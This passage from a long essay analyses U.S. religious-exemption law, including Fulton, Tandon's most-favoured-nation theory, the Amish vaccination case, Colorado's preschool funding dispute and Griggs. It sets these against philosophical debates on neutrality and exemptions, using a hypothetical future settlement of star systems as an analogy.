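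Their best example is Mary Stinemetz, a Jehovah's Witness in Kansas who needed a liver transplant without a blood transfusion. Surgeons in Omaha could do it, and transplants were cheaper there, but the state's Medicaid programme did not pay for care more than 50 miles beyond the Kansas border. Officials had "absolute discretion" to make exceptions but refused her one, and they could not name any state interest that the refusal served. A Kansas court ruled for her in 2011, but by then she was too ill for a transplant, and she died the next year. Her case is stronger support than *Fulton* for treating exemptions as evidence that a rule is not general, because officials had used their discretion against a believer and could not justify it.

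Rothschild's *Individualized Exemptions, Vaccine Mandates, and the New Free Exercise Clause* (2022) objects that *Fulton* extended the principle to officials who had not judged anyone's reasons. In the older cases, officials had judged people's reasons and might not have understood an unfamiliar religion. Almost every government contract leaves somebody some discretion. Oregon's unemployment rules did too, so Rothschild thinks Smith and Black should have won their peyote case if *Fulton* is right. Lingo and Schietzelt (2022) ask why the principle should stop at formal powers to make exceptions when informal ones are everywhere, such as a police officer's power to let a speeding driver off with a warning.

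A government can also avoid *Fulton* easily. Laycock and Berg concede that cities can remove discretionary exceptions from their rules, and Philadelphia would have lost nothing by deleting a clause it said it could not use. *Smith* would then have governed the Catholic agency's case again, which is partly why three of the justices wanted to overrule *Smith* instead.

### One activity treated better

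California's pandemic rules limited gatherings in private homes to three households. Some residents wanted to hold larger meetings at home for Bible study and worship. In *Tandon v. Newsom* (April 2021), two months before *Fulton*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to block the limit for them while their appeal continued. The majority's opinion was short and unsigned, and the Court did not hear oral argument.

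The majority held that strict scrutiny applies whenever a rule treats "any comparable secular activity more favorably than religious exercise". One such activity is enough, so California could not avoid strict scrutiny by applying the same limit to birthday parties when hair salons, shops, cinemas, indoor restaurants and private suites at sports events could all bring more than three households together. Whether two activities are comparable depends on the government's stated interest in the rule, and courts must compare the risks of each activity and ignore "the reasons why people gather". If other activities may go ahead with precautions, the government must show that worship would be more dangerous even with the same precautions.

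Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, agreed that a state must treat religious conduct as well as it treats comparable secular conduct. She thought the obvious comparison was between religious and secular gatherings in homes, which California treated identically. In her view, the law did not require the state to treat "apples and watermelons" the same. She also noted the state experts' uncontested evidence that homes were riskier than shops because people stay longer and talk more, rooms are smaller and have less fresh air, and masks and distancing are harder to enforce.

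Kagan's point about the evidence is hard to answer. If courts compare activities by risk, expert testimony about risk should matter a great deal, and the majority responded by denying that the appeals court had found any difference in risk. Her choice of comparison is easier to dispute, because a virus spreads in restaurants as well as living rooms, and a state could always define a category narrowly enough that it treated everything in it equally.

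Scholars call this approach the most-favoured-nation theory, after trade treaty clauses that promise a country terms as good as any other country gets. Laycock suggested the comparison in a 1990 article on what remained of free exercise after *Smith*. If a state closes ninety kinds of meeting place, including churches, and leaves ten open, a judge looking for hostility would probably see nothing suspicious. But under *Tandon*, the state has to pass strict scrutiny if even one of the ten is as risky as a church service.

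Koppelman (2023) argues in *The Increasingly Dangerous Variants of the "Most-Favored-Nation" Theory of Religious Liberty* that this does not follow from the Hialeah ruling, in which exceptions mattered because they helped prove a purpose. California's officials were almost certainly not thinking about religion when they wrote their limit. *Fulton* did little to clarify the matter. Hornbeck (2021) notes in *General Applicability* that the Court mentioned two definitions of a general law in that case but used only one, and an article on SCOTUSblog observed that the majority did not cite *Tandon*. According to Oleske, the Court's answer on whether believers have a right to exemptions has gone from "no" to "yes" to "no" to "maybe" in six decades, though the Court has not overruled a single precedent.

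### The Amish schools and the medical exemption

A comparator is a permitted activity that a court compares with a banned one. Under *Tandon*, judges must choose comparators by the risk they pose to the interest behind the rule, but a government can describe the same interest in more than one way, and the description can change the comparison. In the case of school vaccination rules, an unvaccinated child can spread measles whether the parents refused the vaccine on religious grounds or a doctor advised against it. A medical exemption therefore undermines a rule meant to stop measles from spreading in the same way as a religious one. But it helps if the rule is meant to protect health, because it spares children whom the vaccine would injure.

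Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, preferred the narrower description when the Court declined to hear a case about New York health workers in 2022. Thomas wrote of "considerable confusion" over whether a mandate can be general if it exempts secular conduct that frustrates "the specific interest that the mandate serves", a passage that lawyers for some Amish schools later quoted in their *Reply Brief* (2025). Koppelman accuses Gorsuch of repeatedly misdescribing a law's purpose to find that religious conduct harms that purpose no more than conduct the law permits.

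The Amish case, *Miller v. McDonald*, began with a measles outbreak. From 1966 New York excused children from its school vaccination law if a doctor certified that a vaccine would harm them or if their parents had religious objections. In 2018 and 2019 the United States had its worst measles outbreak in more than 25 years, centred on New York. Health officials in New York City traced 44 cases to one child with a religious exemption. In June 2019 the legislature repealed the religious exemption and kept the medical one. The state later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting children without proof of vaccination, and in 2023 the schools and Amish parents sued.

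They lost in the trial court and on appeal. In December 2025 the Supreme Court set the appeal judgment aside and, as SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald* page records, sent the case back for reconsideration in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, the ruling on storybooks in Maryland schools. The essay *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal* notes that the justices had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions. But the federal appeals court that covers New York reached the same result again on June 30, 2026. The Second Circuit's *Miller v. McDonald* (2026) gives three reasons why the medical exemption was not comparable to the religious one:

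- **Purpose.** The state wanted to protect the health of all New Yorkers, particularly children. Excusing children whom a vaccine would harm serves that aim, and excusing religious objectors works against it.
- **Scope.** A medical exemption covers a specific vaccine and needs renewing every year. The religious exemption had covered every vaccine for as long as the child was at the school.
- **Numbers.** Before the repeal, religious exemptions outnumbered medical ones by five to one. The Amish replied that their own small and isolated communities posed less risk than all the medically exempt children in the state put together. The judges answered that nearly all the pupils in Amish schools were unvaccinated, and that clusters like these were what had worried the legislature.

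The argument from purpose depends on the broad description of the state's interest. The legislative record supports that description but also the narrow one, since the bill's sponsors spoke of preventing "disease outbreaks" by keeping vaccination rates high. The argument about clusters is stronger because it works on either description. Its weak point is the Amish allegation that up to half the pupils in one school had medical exemptions, while another school in the same community had none. If so, New York was tolerating a cluster there too, although each of those exemptions might have covered only one vaccine. The judges considered this allegation only as evidence that school officials had the kind of discretion that made Philadelphia lose its case. They found that officials had no such discretion, because the law requires an exemption for any child who meets a medical standard and lets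 schools decide only whether the paperwork is sufficient.

The judges also decided that *Mahmoud* did not help the Amish. That ruling covers burdens "of the same character" as the one in *Yoder*, and a vaccination rule does not affect what a school teaches children or expose them to ideas their parents reject. The Amish argued that an injection is irreversible, whereas parents can counter a storybook's message at home. The court replied that a burden can be heavier without being of the same kind. The federal appeals court for West Virginia had taken a similar view of that state's vaccination law in April. By October 2026 the New York case was back before the Supreme Court, according to Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026).

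The same ambiguity affects rules that have nothing to do with medicine. Suppose the delegates who capped uninhabited structures had made an exception for telescopes:

| Rule | Exception | An interest the exception undermines | An interest the exception fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| School vaccination | Children whom a vaccine would harm | Stopping the spread of measles | Protecting health |
| Hialeah's ban on sacrifice | Hunting and pest control | Preventing animals from suffering | Preventing animals from suffering without good reason |
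| Cap on uninhabited structures | Telescopes | Saving matter | Saving matter for useful projects |

The broad descriptions of the last two rules include the claim that the outsiders have no good reason for what they do. Hialeah's lawyers relied on that claim, and if judges accept such descriptions, almost no exception will count against a rule. Protecting health is different because it requires no view about whether God forbids vaccines. A judge might therefore ask whether the exception advances the same interest as the rule. Sparing a child from a dangerous injection protects health, but letting people hunt hogs does not protect animals, and building a large telescope does not save matter. This test would stop governments from defining the interest to include their own preferences, but it would not settle every case. A judge would still have to decide whether New York's real interest was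 health or only the control of infection.

### Whether most laws would fail

Koppelman's main objection is that few government purposes "are pursued with monomaniacal intensity", so a determined judge could find a comparable exception in almost any law. Ambulances may break the speed limit, which endangers other drivers. If judges may consider only risk and not reasons, someone driving equally fast to a religious service could argue for an exemption too. A judge could avoid this absurd result by reasoning that speed limits and ambulances both protect life, but many exceptions serve a purpose quite different from the law's own. For example, the federal ban on employment discrimination does not apply to businesses with fewer than fifteen employees. Rothschild (2025), in *The Impossibility of Religious Equality*, reports that a federal trial court in Texas held that the ban was not generally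 applicable because of this exemption.

Lower courts have also found exceptions where the government said there were none. Western Michigan University required its athletes to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and told them by text message that it would consider medical and religious exemptions individually. It let religious objectors keep their scholarships but did not let them play. The university argued that it had offered only to protect scholarships. As Rothschild's 2022 article recounts, a federal judge read the message as also covering play, and decided that the university had exercised discretion and that its policy was not general.

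Rothschild argues that governments will almost always fail strict scrutiny, because the exception that triggers it also suggests that the government's interest is not compelling or that its rule is not narrowly tailored. According to Koppelman, Alito has drawn this inference. Taken literally, it would entitle believers to an exemption however much harm the exemption did. Koppelman doubts that the Court can follow its own logic that far, and expects it to apply the theory selectively, in favour of believers it likes and against laws it dislikes. The vaccine cases give some support to his doubt. Before 2021, according to Rothschild, American courts had rejected every free-exercise challenge to a vaccine mandate. Some judges then began to accept such challenges, but the appeals courts in New York and West Virginia have since rejected them.

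### What an exception reveals

Supporters of the theory answer that exceptions are informative even when they are common. When California allowed indoor dining, it accepted some extra infections for the sake of restaurants, their customers and their staff. If the state still banned a prayer meeting that would cause no more infections, it had judged prayer to be worth less than indoor dining. Kennedy objected to a similar judgment in the Hialeah case, writing that the city "devalues religious reasons for killing". Officials can make such a judgment without malice, perhaps because they eat out regularly but do not pray themselves.

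In Locke's calf example, lawmakers who ban slaughter lose their own veal, which gives them a reason for restraint. Exemptions also remove that restraint. A legislature that exempts the people most likely to complain has little reason to hesitate, and the people still bound by the law may be too few to change it. This argument does not assume that religion is especially valuable, so it is probably the most useful one for a settlement among groups that disagree about religion's value.

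Many scholars accept some version of the reply. Mark Storslee argues that if government makes exemptions, it must include religion among them, and Nelson Tebbe endorses the principle "as a matter of ideal theory", though not every result the Court has reached with it. Koppelman himself thinks there is a case for Laycock's original version, and reports that Laycock has repudiated some of the later ones. Laycock and Berg acknowledge that the theory complicates every lawsuit, because nobody knows which secular exceptions are close enough to count. Courts had to decide, for instance, whether a church service was more like a casino, a large shop or an outdoor restaurant. They want the Court to overrule the part of *Smith* that leaves believers unprotected against general laws, so that believers would no longer need to find a comparable secular exception.

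Rothschild rejects the principle that government must treat religion at least as well as comparable secular activities. The Court describes this as equality, but it puts religion first in practice because government need not treat secular activities as well as religion. Tolerating a risk for one purpose also does not commit a government to tolerating it for every other purpose. A state that kept hospitals open in a pandemic had not decided that all other indoor gatherings were worth the same number of infections. Rothschild prefers a rule against intentional discrimination, based on the idea that government must not persecute religions.

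The reply is convincing about private suites at sports events, since few people would argue that these matter more than worship, but much less convincing about hospitals. To tell the two cases apart, though, a judge must compare the value of the activities, which *Tandon* was supposed to make unnecessary.

A right to most-favoured treatment would give the shrine-builders some help. If the delegates exempted telescopes from the cap, the shrine-builders could cite that exemption and demand to know why a shrine of the same size wastes more matter, without having to prove what anyone intended. But in a settlement that gave no value system priority, every other holder would have the same right, so one exception could lead to exemptions for all of them. Delegates who foresaw this might grant no exceptions. They would lose very little by this if none of them wanted a large telescope, and the shrine-builders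 would have no exemption to compare their shrines with.

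## Conduct conditions on public benefits

A settlement that divided the future would probably offer the shrine-builders star systems on certain terms, and withhold or take back the systems if they refused or broke those terms. It would probably not imprison them for building shrines, so the law on public benefits is a closer guide to shares than the law on crimes. Adell Sherbert and Alfred Smith both sought unemployment pay, and since 2017 the Supreme Court has decided a series of cases about grants and school funding. It has been strict with governments that refuse money to an organisation for being religious or for teaching religion, but much more tolerant of conditions on how an organisation treats people.

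### Being religious and teaching religion

Missouri reimbursed non-profit organisations that resurfaced their playgrounds with rubber from old tyres. A church in Columbia applied for its preschool and ranked fifth of 44 applicants in a year when the state awarded 14 grants. Officials turned it down because they read the state constitution as barring public money for churches. In *Trinity Lutheran v. Comer* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled for the church by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that Missouri had made it choose between remaining a church and competing for a grant. In a footnote that only three other justices joined, he added that the case did not concern religious uses of public money.

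*Espinoza v. Montana Department of Revenue* (2020) applied the principle to schools. Montana gave a tax credit of up to $150 to people who donated to private-school scholarships, but officials would not let families spend the scholarships at religious schools. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a state need not subsidise private education, but if it does, it may not disqualify schools just for being religious.

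Missouri and Montana had imposed creed conditions, but other states could still argue that they objected only to what the money would buy. Maine made this argument in *Carson v. Makin* (2022). Many of its rural districts have no secondary school, so the state pays for pupils to attend a school their parents choose. A church could own an eligible school, but the school could not promote a faith or teach other subjects from a religious point of view. The Court struck down this rule by six votes to three, because teaching children a faith is much of what a religious school is for. The reasoning is persuasive, since a state that funds Catholic schools only if they do not teach Catholicism offers Catholics little.

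### How an organisation treats people

Bob Jones University in South Carolina believed that the Bible forbade interracial dating and marriage, and it expelled students who broke its rule against both. The Internal Revenue Service withdrew the university's tax exemption, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision by eight votes to one in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). Chief Justice Burger accepted that losing the exemption would hurt such religious schools but wrote that it would "not prevent those schools from observing their religious tenets". He still applied the strict test of the time and found that the government had a compelling interest in ending racial discrimination in education. He also gave a reason that applies only to benefits, which is that when one organisation pays no tax, other taxpayers become its "indirect and vicarious 'donors'".

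Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but not with the suggestion that exempt organisations must serve the government's policies. He thought tax exemptions were an "indispensable means of limiting the influence of governmental orthodoxy".

In *Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2010), a public law school in San Francisco gave recognised student groups money, rooms and the use of its name, on condition that they accept any student who wanted to join. The Christian Legal Society required members to sign a statement of faith and excluded people for "unrepentant homosexual conduct", so the school refused to recognise it. The Court sided with the school, five to four. Justice Ginsburg wrote that the school was "dangling the carrot of subsidy, not wielding the stick of prohibition", since the society could still meet and choose its members without recognition. She rejected the society's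 free-exercise claim in a footnote that relied on *Smith*.

The school's rule was so general that even the Democratic club had to admit Republicans. Justice Alito said in dissent that the school had announced the rule only after the society sued, and he called it a pretext. If he was right, the rule was a disguised way to exclude the society. The majority left that question to the lower courts because both sides had agreed to treat the rule as applying to everyone.

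The Court has also held that government may define the programme it funds, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), Congress could decide what its grants to fight HIV would pay for, but could not require recipients to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. This limit helps organisations that do most of their work outside the programme, but it would do little for the holders of a share, who might have no other place to live or work.

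### Colorado's free preschools

In 2020 Colorado voters approved funding for free preschool in the year before kindergarten. The programme pays for 15 hours a week, worth about $6,300 a year per child, at around 2,000 public, private and religious preschools. The State of Colorado's *Major Win For Colorado Families & Popular Free Universal Preschool in Colorado* (2025) credits the programme with raising the state from 27th to third nationally for preschool enrolment.

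A preschool that accepts the programme's funding must give every child an equal opportunity to enrol, regardless of the family's income, housing, race, ethnicity or religion, or any family member's sexual orientation, gender identity or disabilities. The condition applies only to services that the programme funds. A participating Catholic preschool may still teach that marriage is between a man and a woman.

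The Archdiocese of Denver oversees 34 preschools, which it sees as helping parents raise their children in the faith. *Brief for Petitioners* (Rassbach, Reaves and colleagues, 2026) states that parents must sign a statement supporting the Church's teachings, and that the archdiocese asks heads not to admit children whose families disagree with its views on sex and marriage. In January 2023 it told its preschools not to join the programme. The next month it joined other religious schools in asking for an exemption, and the state replied that it had no power to grant one. Two parishes sued that August, and a couple with a child at one of the preschools later joined the case. *Brief on the Merits for Respondents* (Weiser, Stevenson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parishes' witnesses said their schools would refuse the children of same-sex parents.

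The condition does not look like a disguised exclusion. The trial judge found no hostility to religion, and officials had set up a working group to help religious preschools take part. More than forty religious providers joined in the first year, including six preschools run by the archdiocese's charity, which serves poor families and does not ask them to support Catholic teaching. The burden on the parishes seems incidental, so they need an argument that does not depend on anyone's motives.

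The parishes argue that *Carson* protects them because the state excluded them for a religious practice, whatever the law's wording. Otherwise, they warn, a state could ban the practices of schools it dislikes without mentioning religion. Rassbach and colleagues say Maine replaced its old exclusion with an anti-discrimination rule and repealed an exemption for religious schools. In *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Lisa Roy*, a brief supporting the parishes, Meiser (2025) likewise accuses some states of trying to evade the Court's funding decisions. Maine's history might be good evidence against it, but Colorado had no exclusion of religious schools to replace when it opened its programme to them.

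The parishes' other argument is that Colorado's condition is not generally applicable, because the state allows exceptions:

- Some preschools may reserve places for poor children or for children with disabilities, although the condition mentions both income and disability.
- Officials may approve other preferences, for instance for children from "a specific community". The programme's director testified that a preschool could admit only gender-nonconforming children, or give priority to children of colour.
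- A preschool that falls short of the programme's standards may take part for a limited time while it works towards meeting them.

The state replies that special help for poor and disabled children promotes equal opportunity. A preschool with staff trained to teach blind children has to keep places for them, or they may end up somewhere that cannot teach them. Officials approved 17 special requests in the first year, and the state says none of them broke the condition. It also argues that a preschool that intends to keep excluding families cannot claim to be working towards compliance. It concedes that the director was wrong about the hypothetical preferences she was asked about, but denies that her mistake gave her power to waive the law.

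The point about disability is convincing, but the director's testimony is more awkward for the state. She thought the law allowed preferences for groups that had suffered discrimination in the past, and the parishes' lawyers write that she did not know whether Catholics had. Her mistake suggests how officials might use a vague power to approve preferences, though it does not prove that she could make exceptions.

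Colorado had also let religious preschools give priority to members of their own congregations. The trial judge held that this exception meant the ban on religious preferences was not generally applicable, and barred the state from enforcing the ban against the parishes while the exception lasted. The state then abolished the exception, which officials had created to help religious preschools, so the lawsuit left those preschools with less freedom to choose their pupils.

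In September 2025 three judges of the Tenth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, ruled unanimously for the state. They distinguished *Carson* because Colorado welcomed religious schools and let them teach religion. They agreed that the places for poor and disabled children were not exceptions, and found that officials had no discretion to waive the condition. They therefore applied *Smith* and rational-basis review. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado's Preschool Program Survives Constitutional Challenge* (2025) quotes them as saying that if a school takes state money meant for universal education, "its doors must be open to all".

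The judges added that even if the disability and income preferences were exceptions, they would not be comparable to the one the parishes wanted, because each characteristic on the list presents a different barrier to preschool. The parishes' lawyers answer that on this reasoning Colorado could fund a preschool for white families only and still call its ban on excluding gay families general. This is a good objection to treating each characteristic separately, but it does not answer the judges' main point that the preferences help to achieve equal access.

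On April 20, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on two questions, but not to reconsider *Smith*. The first is whether believers who argue that a rule is not generally applicable must show that officials have unlimited discretion or that the rule exempts identical secular conduct. The second is whether *Carson* displaces *Smith* only when a government explicitly excludes religious people or institutions. The Court's docket showed no decision in early December, a month after the hearing. Commentators on both sides expected Colorado to lose. Dunn (2026), in *More First Amendment Folly in Colorado*, thought the hearing was a bad sign for the state. Balls & Strikes' *Supreme Court Leaning Yes on Publicly Financed Discrimination Against 4-Year-Olds* (2026) predicted the same result but disapproved of it.

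If the parishes win because of the exceptions, Colorado will have more trouble rewriting its rule than Philadelphia did. Philadelphia could delete a waiver that nobody had used, but Colorado's preschools for poor and disabled children depend on being able to select those children. If the parishes win under *Carson*, even a condition with no exceptions could face strict scrutiny.

### Whether people can refuse a benefit

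Ginsburg's distinction between carrot and stick makes intuitive sense, because no Colorado official can close a Catholic preschool for choosing its families, and a preschool that turns down the money may carry on as it did before the programme. But the Court had reasoned in *Sherbert* that losing a benefit can put the same pressure on a believer as a fine. Justice Scalia made a related argument in his dissent in *Locke v. Davey* (2004), where the Court let Washington State withhold a scholarship from a student training to be a minister. He wrote that a generally available benefit becomes "part of the baseline against which burdens on religion are measured", so withholding it because of religion is like imposing a special tax.

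The disagreement is about what to compare the parishes with. They are clearly worse off than preschools that take the money, but compared with their own position before the programme, they may seem to have lost nothing.

An institution that goes without a universal benefit can end up worse off than if the benefit did not exist. Suppose a Catholic preschool and a secular one each charge $8,000 a year. If the state pays $6,300 towards the fee at the secular preschool only, parents pay $1,700 there and still pay $8,000 at the Catholic one. Some parents who preferred the Catholic preschool will leave, and it may have to close even though the state has not banned it. A grant for a few playgrounds would not have this effect.

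It is unclear whether this has happened in Denver. The parishes' lawyers report that enrolment in the archdiocese's preschools has fallen by almost 20 percent and that two have closed. The state's lawyers say that no evidence in the record links any school's difficulties to the programme. The archdiocese's superintendent testified that there was no "major hit on enrollment", but that testimony dates from the programme's first school year or earlier, so it is weak evidence of what happened afterwards. One of the closed schools had been losing pupils for years amid reports of a "toxic culture". The parishes have not shown how much of the decline the programme caused.

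The federal government, which supports the parishes, argues that *Smith* covers only criminal laws and that benefits require a stricter test. The state's lawyers object that this would protect believers better against losing a grant than against going to prison. The objection is strong as long as *Smith* remains law, but opponents of *Smith* could use it to argue for more protection against criminal laws too.

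According to the Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (2026), Justice Kavanaugh asked at the hearing why there was a dispute when every family could find a good preschool that suited it. Helen Norton, for the state, replied that preschools are not "interchangeable", because families need one that fits their lives.

Norton's answer is correct, but it also helps the parishes. If a same-sex couple is harmed by having to look elsewhere, so are Catholic parents who can get free preschool only by giving up a Catholic one. The parishes have the same problem in reverse, since their lawyers say excluded families could easily find a comparable preschool nearby. Each side thinks the other's families have good substitutes. The two losses still differ, because the Catholic couple who sued have missed out on more than $12,000 but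 can send their children to the preschool they want, while a same-sex couple cannot enroll a child there at any price.

If the settlement divided everything within reach, a share of the future would have no substitute. A preschool that refuses Colorado's money still has its building and can charge fees, but shrine-builders who refused a share because of the cap on uninhabited structures would have nothing to build even one shrine with. They would be better off under an ordinary ban on shrines, because they would keep their star systems for other purposes.

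Calling a share a benefit also suggests that the people handing it out owned it first. Colorado raised the money it spends on preschools, but nobody yet owns the distant galaxies that delegates would award. The shrine-builders can therefore fairly compare themselves with other holders rather than with people who have nothing. Their complaint would be even stronger if the delegates took back a share after the shrine-builders had settled it, as Congress took the Mormon Church's property. Shares can still come with conditions, but delegates should have as good a reason for a condition as they would need for a ban, and the shrine-builders' freedom to refuse the share is not a good enough reason.

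### Paying for other people's conduct

If believers could take public money on whatever terms their faith required, everyone else would have to fund conduct that might harm others. Weiser and colleagues list some of the conditions that states now attach to their funding. Schools may not beat children, teachers must be drug-free at work, and domestic violence shelters must keep victims' information from their spouses. If the parishes' rule became law, the state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny whenever someone had a sincere religious objection to one of these conditions.

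Most of these rules would probably survive, because they prevent serious injuries. But a state would have to defend them against one objector after another, and it might decide to fund only public institutions instead. Religious preschools could then get no public money.

The worry combines a complaint from the people who pay with one from the people who are harmed. The payers' complaint is weak by itself, because governments spend everybody's taxes on things that some taxpayers think are wicked. *Carson*, for example, requires Maine's taxpayers to support the teaching of religions they may consider false. Burger's point about vicarious donors was persuasive in *Bob Jones* mainly because racial discrimination in education was so harmful.

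The families who are turned away have a better complaint. The trial judge found that same-sex parents are disproportionately likely to be poor, that many parents need a preschool close to home or work, and that in some rural areas the only one available to same-sex parents is religious. The parishes answer that no such family has ever complained of discrimination by the archdiocese's preschools, but this is weak evidence because parents may not apply to a school that tells them in advance what it believes. One of the parishes had also refused to enrol a fifth-grader with same-sex parents in its school.

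The parishes suggest that the programme's website could show which preschools exclude some families and direct those families to other preschools. The state replies that it wants to prevent exclusion, and that this would only warn families about it. A compromise would let religious preschools choose their families only where other funded preschools are within easy reach. This would deal with the practical hardship but not the insult of being turned away from a state-funded preschool.

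The payers' complaint would be even weaker in a divided future, where no group would have to pay taxes towards another's projects. Nobody else could have the star systems that went to the shrine-builders, but the others would lose just as much if the shrine-builders filled those systems with cities. That loss is therefore no reason to cap the number of shrines. To justify a cap, the delegates would have to show that the shrines harmed somebody outside the shrine-builders' share, or somebody living inside it who had no say.

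## Neutral rules that burden one creed far more than others

Suppose the delegates who capped uninhabited structures had nothing against shrines and could show that wasted matter harmed other holders. Their rule would still take almost everything from the shrine-builders and very little from anyone else, and it would stand under *Smith*. Philosophers disagree about whether such a rule can be unfair, and two European courts recently considered the question in a dispute about how Belgian slaughterhouses kill sheep and cattle.

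### Neutrality of aim, effect and treatment

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished two ways a state can be neutral. A state is neutral in aim if it does not aim to favour any way of life. It is neutral in effect if its laws make no way of life harder to follow, or less likely to win followers, than another. Rawls thought that a just state could be neutral in aim but that no state could be neutral in effect, because any set of institutions helps some ways of life to spread and causes others to shrink. For example, a sect whose members stay only because they know of nothing else will lose people wherever children go to good schools.

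The political theorist Alan Patten added neutrality of treatment in *Equal Recognition* (2014). It depends on how much the state helps or hinders each way of life, regardless of what officials intended or how many followers each ends up with. If a country closes every office on Sunday because a common day off is convenient, the rule may be neutral in aim, but Christians automatically get their day of worship off, while Jews have to negotiate for theirs. If each worker could choose a day off, the country would treat both groups alike, even if synagogues kept losing members for other reasons.

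Patten (2016), in *Religious Exemptions and Fairness*, accepts that a government may sometimes choose an arrangement that suits some citizens better because an even-handed one would cost much more. The delegates could hardly justify their cap this way. If they were worried about waste, they could have limited how much matter each holder used up, for shrines or anything else.

### Indirect discrimination

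In employment law, Europeans call it indirect discrimination when a rule applies to everybody but falls much harder on one group without a good enough reason. Americans usually call it disparate impact. The leading American case began at a power plant in North Carolina, where Duke Power had openly kept its Black employees in the lowest-paid department. Since 1955, the company had also required a high school diploma from people it hired for its better departments. When the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made the segregation illegal, Duke Power extended the diploma requirement to workers who wanted to transfer out of the lowest-paid department and added intelligence tests. In 1960, about 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men.

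An appeals court found no discriminatory intent behind the tests and upheld them, as the North Carolina History Project's *Griggs v. Duke Power* recounts. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. According to the summary of the United States Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the company had not intended either requirement to measure whether someone could learn a particular job. White employees hired earlier without diplomas were doing their jobs well. Chief Justice Burger wrote, as quoted in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, that the Act also forbids practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show a business necessity.

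The workers therefore had to show only that the rule shut out far more Black people than white people, not what the company's managers wanted. The company then had to justify the rule. A disguised exclusion is wrong because of its aim, so the evidence is about motives and design. The same rule can be a disguised exclusion and also burden one group far more than others. Duke Power introduced its new test requirement on the day the Act took effect, which looks suspicious, but the Court could rule against the company without deciding whether it was still trying to keep Black workers out.

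*Griggs* interpreted a statute, but in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the Court held that the Constitution's equal protection guarantee forbids only intentional discrimination. It later took a similar position on religion in *Smith*.

Even where it applies, *Griggs* does little to help a group burdened by a useful rule. A fire service may require recruits to carry heavy equipment up a staircase, even though more men than women can do it. The requirements at the power plant achieved so little that abolishing them did almost no harm. Followers of a creed who seek relief from a worthwhile rule need a different argument.

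### Barry's dilemma

The British philosopher Brian Barry argued in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that such a creed is seldom entitled to relief. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every restriction burdens some people more than others, because it matters most to those who want to do what it forbids. An unequal burden is therefore not unfair in itself.
2. Lawmakers need a reason strong enough to justify the loss of liberty.
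3. If they have one, it applies to everybody whose conduct does the harm, whatever their motive.
4. If they do not, they should repeal or change the rule for everybody.
5. In either case, they should rarely keep the rule and exempt one group.

Animal slaughter was one of Barry's examples. As Patten explains, Barry thought a society could coherently either let people decide for themselves how much an animal's pain matters or decide collectively that some ways of killing are too cruel to allow. But he saw no sense in banning cruel methods and then permitting them for religious reasons, since the animal suffers just as much.

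According to Zala, Barry thought generosity or social prudence could justify exemptions but justice could not, so legislators would do no wrong by refusing them. In *Liberalism and Membership*, a 2002 review of Barry's book, Mitnick objects that this leaves a minority's religious practice to the will of the majority. The objection is awkward for Barry, who had written in an earlier book that denying religious expression "leaves a gap in life that cannot be filled". Small groups do sometimes win exemptions, and Barry described a well-organised Amish lobby that had obtained a large proportion of all those granted on religious grounds in the United States. But this suggests that exemptions go to groups with good organisers and a sympathetic public, which may not be the groups that lose most.

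The weakest step in Barry's argument is the claim that a strong enough reason applies to everybody. Patten points out that this claim depends on refusing to weigh a law's purpose against what each person loses. In an invented example, a ban prevents 5 units of harm for each person who obeys it. Most people lose 2 units by obeying, so the ban is worth imposing on them. A believer who has to give up a central rite loses 8, so the reason is too weak to justify imposing the ban on the believer, and the best rule includes an exemption. Barry could answer that officials cannot measure these losses, and that a devoted hunter might lose 8 units too.

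Some exemptions are easier to defend because the rule still achieves its purpose when a few people are excused. An army that needs 100,000 conscripts from a million eligible men can excuse 2,000 Quakers and still fill its ranks. A disease stops spreading once enough people are immune, so a few unvaccinated children do little harm if they live far apart. In such cases, lawmakers have a strong reason to make most people comply, but not to make everyone comply. They must still decide whom to excuse, and another man may have to go to war in a Quaker's place. This defense does not work for exemptions from slaughter rules, because each sheep killed while conscious suffers no matter how the others are killed.

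### Who should bear the cost of a belief

Bhikhu Parekh, a political theorist who debated these questions with Barry, argued that identical rules don't always give people equal opportunities, because whether someone can use an opportunity depends partly on their culture. Britain's helmet law let anybody ride a motorcycle with a helmet, but a Sikh who felt bound to wear a turban could not ride. In Parekh's view, Parliament made opportunities more equal when it exempted turbaned Sikhs in 1976. Barry replied that Sikhs had the same opportunity as everyone else and chose not to use it. He made a similar point about kosher and halal meat, arguing that people who object to stunning can stop eating meat.

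Barry was right to distinguish a religious duty from a physical disability, but he made the choice sound easier than it is. Sikhs cannot stop believing in a duty just because they would like to ride motorcycles. That does not mean other people should bear the burden of the belief.

Peter Jones, another political theorist, argued in *Bearing the Consequences of Belief* (1994) that people should normally bear the burdens of their own beliefs, because beliefs belong to them in a way that an illness does not. A believer who has to make an expensive pilgrimage, for example, cannot reasonably expect an atheist to pay for it.

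This is persuasive when the burden comes from the belief alone. Fasting is hard wherever one does it. But keeping a Saturday Sabbath is a burden mainly where employers want people to work on Saturdays, and employers could have arranged the week differently. Patten also thinks people should bear the burden of aims they could adjust, but only once they have fair access to resources and opportunities. Jones's principle cannot show that a particular arrangement was fair. American employment law divides the burden between employer and worker. Since *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), an employer has had to accommodate a worker's religious practice unless this would substantially increase the costs of its business.

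### Equal regard, conscience and integrity

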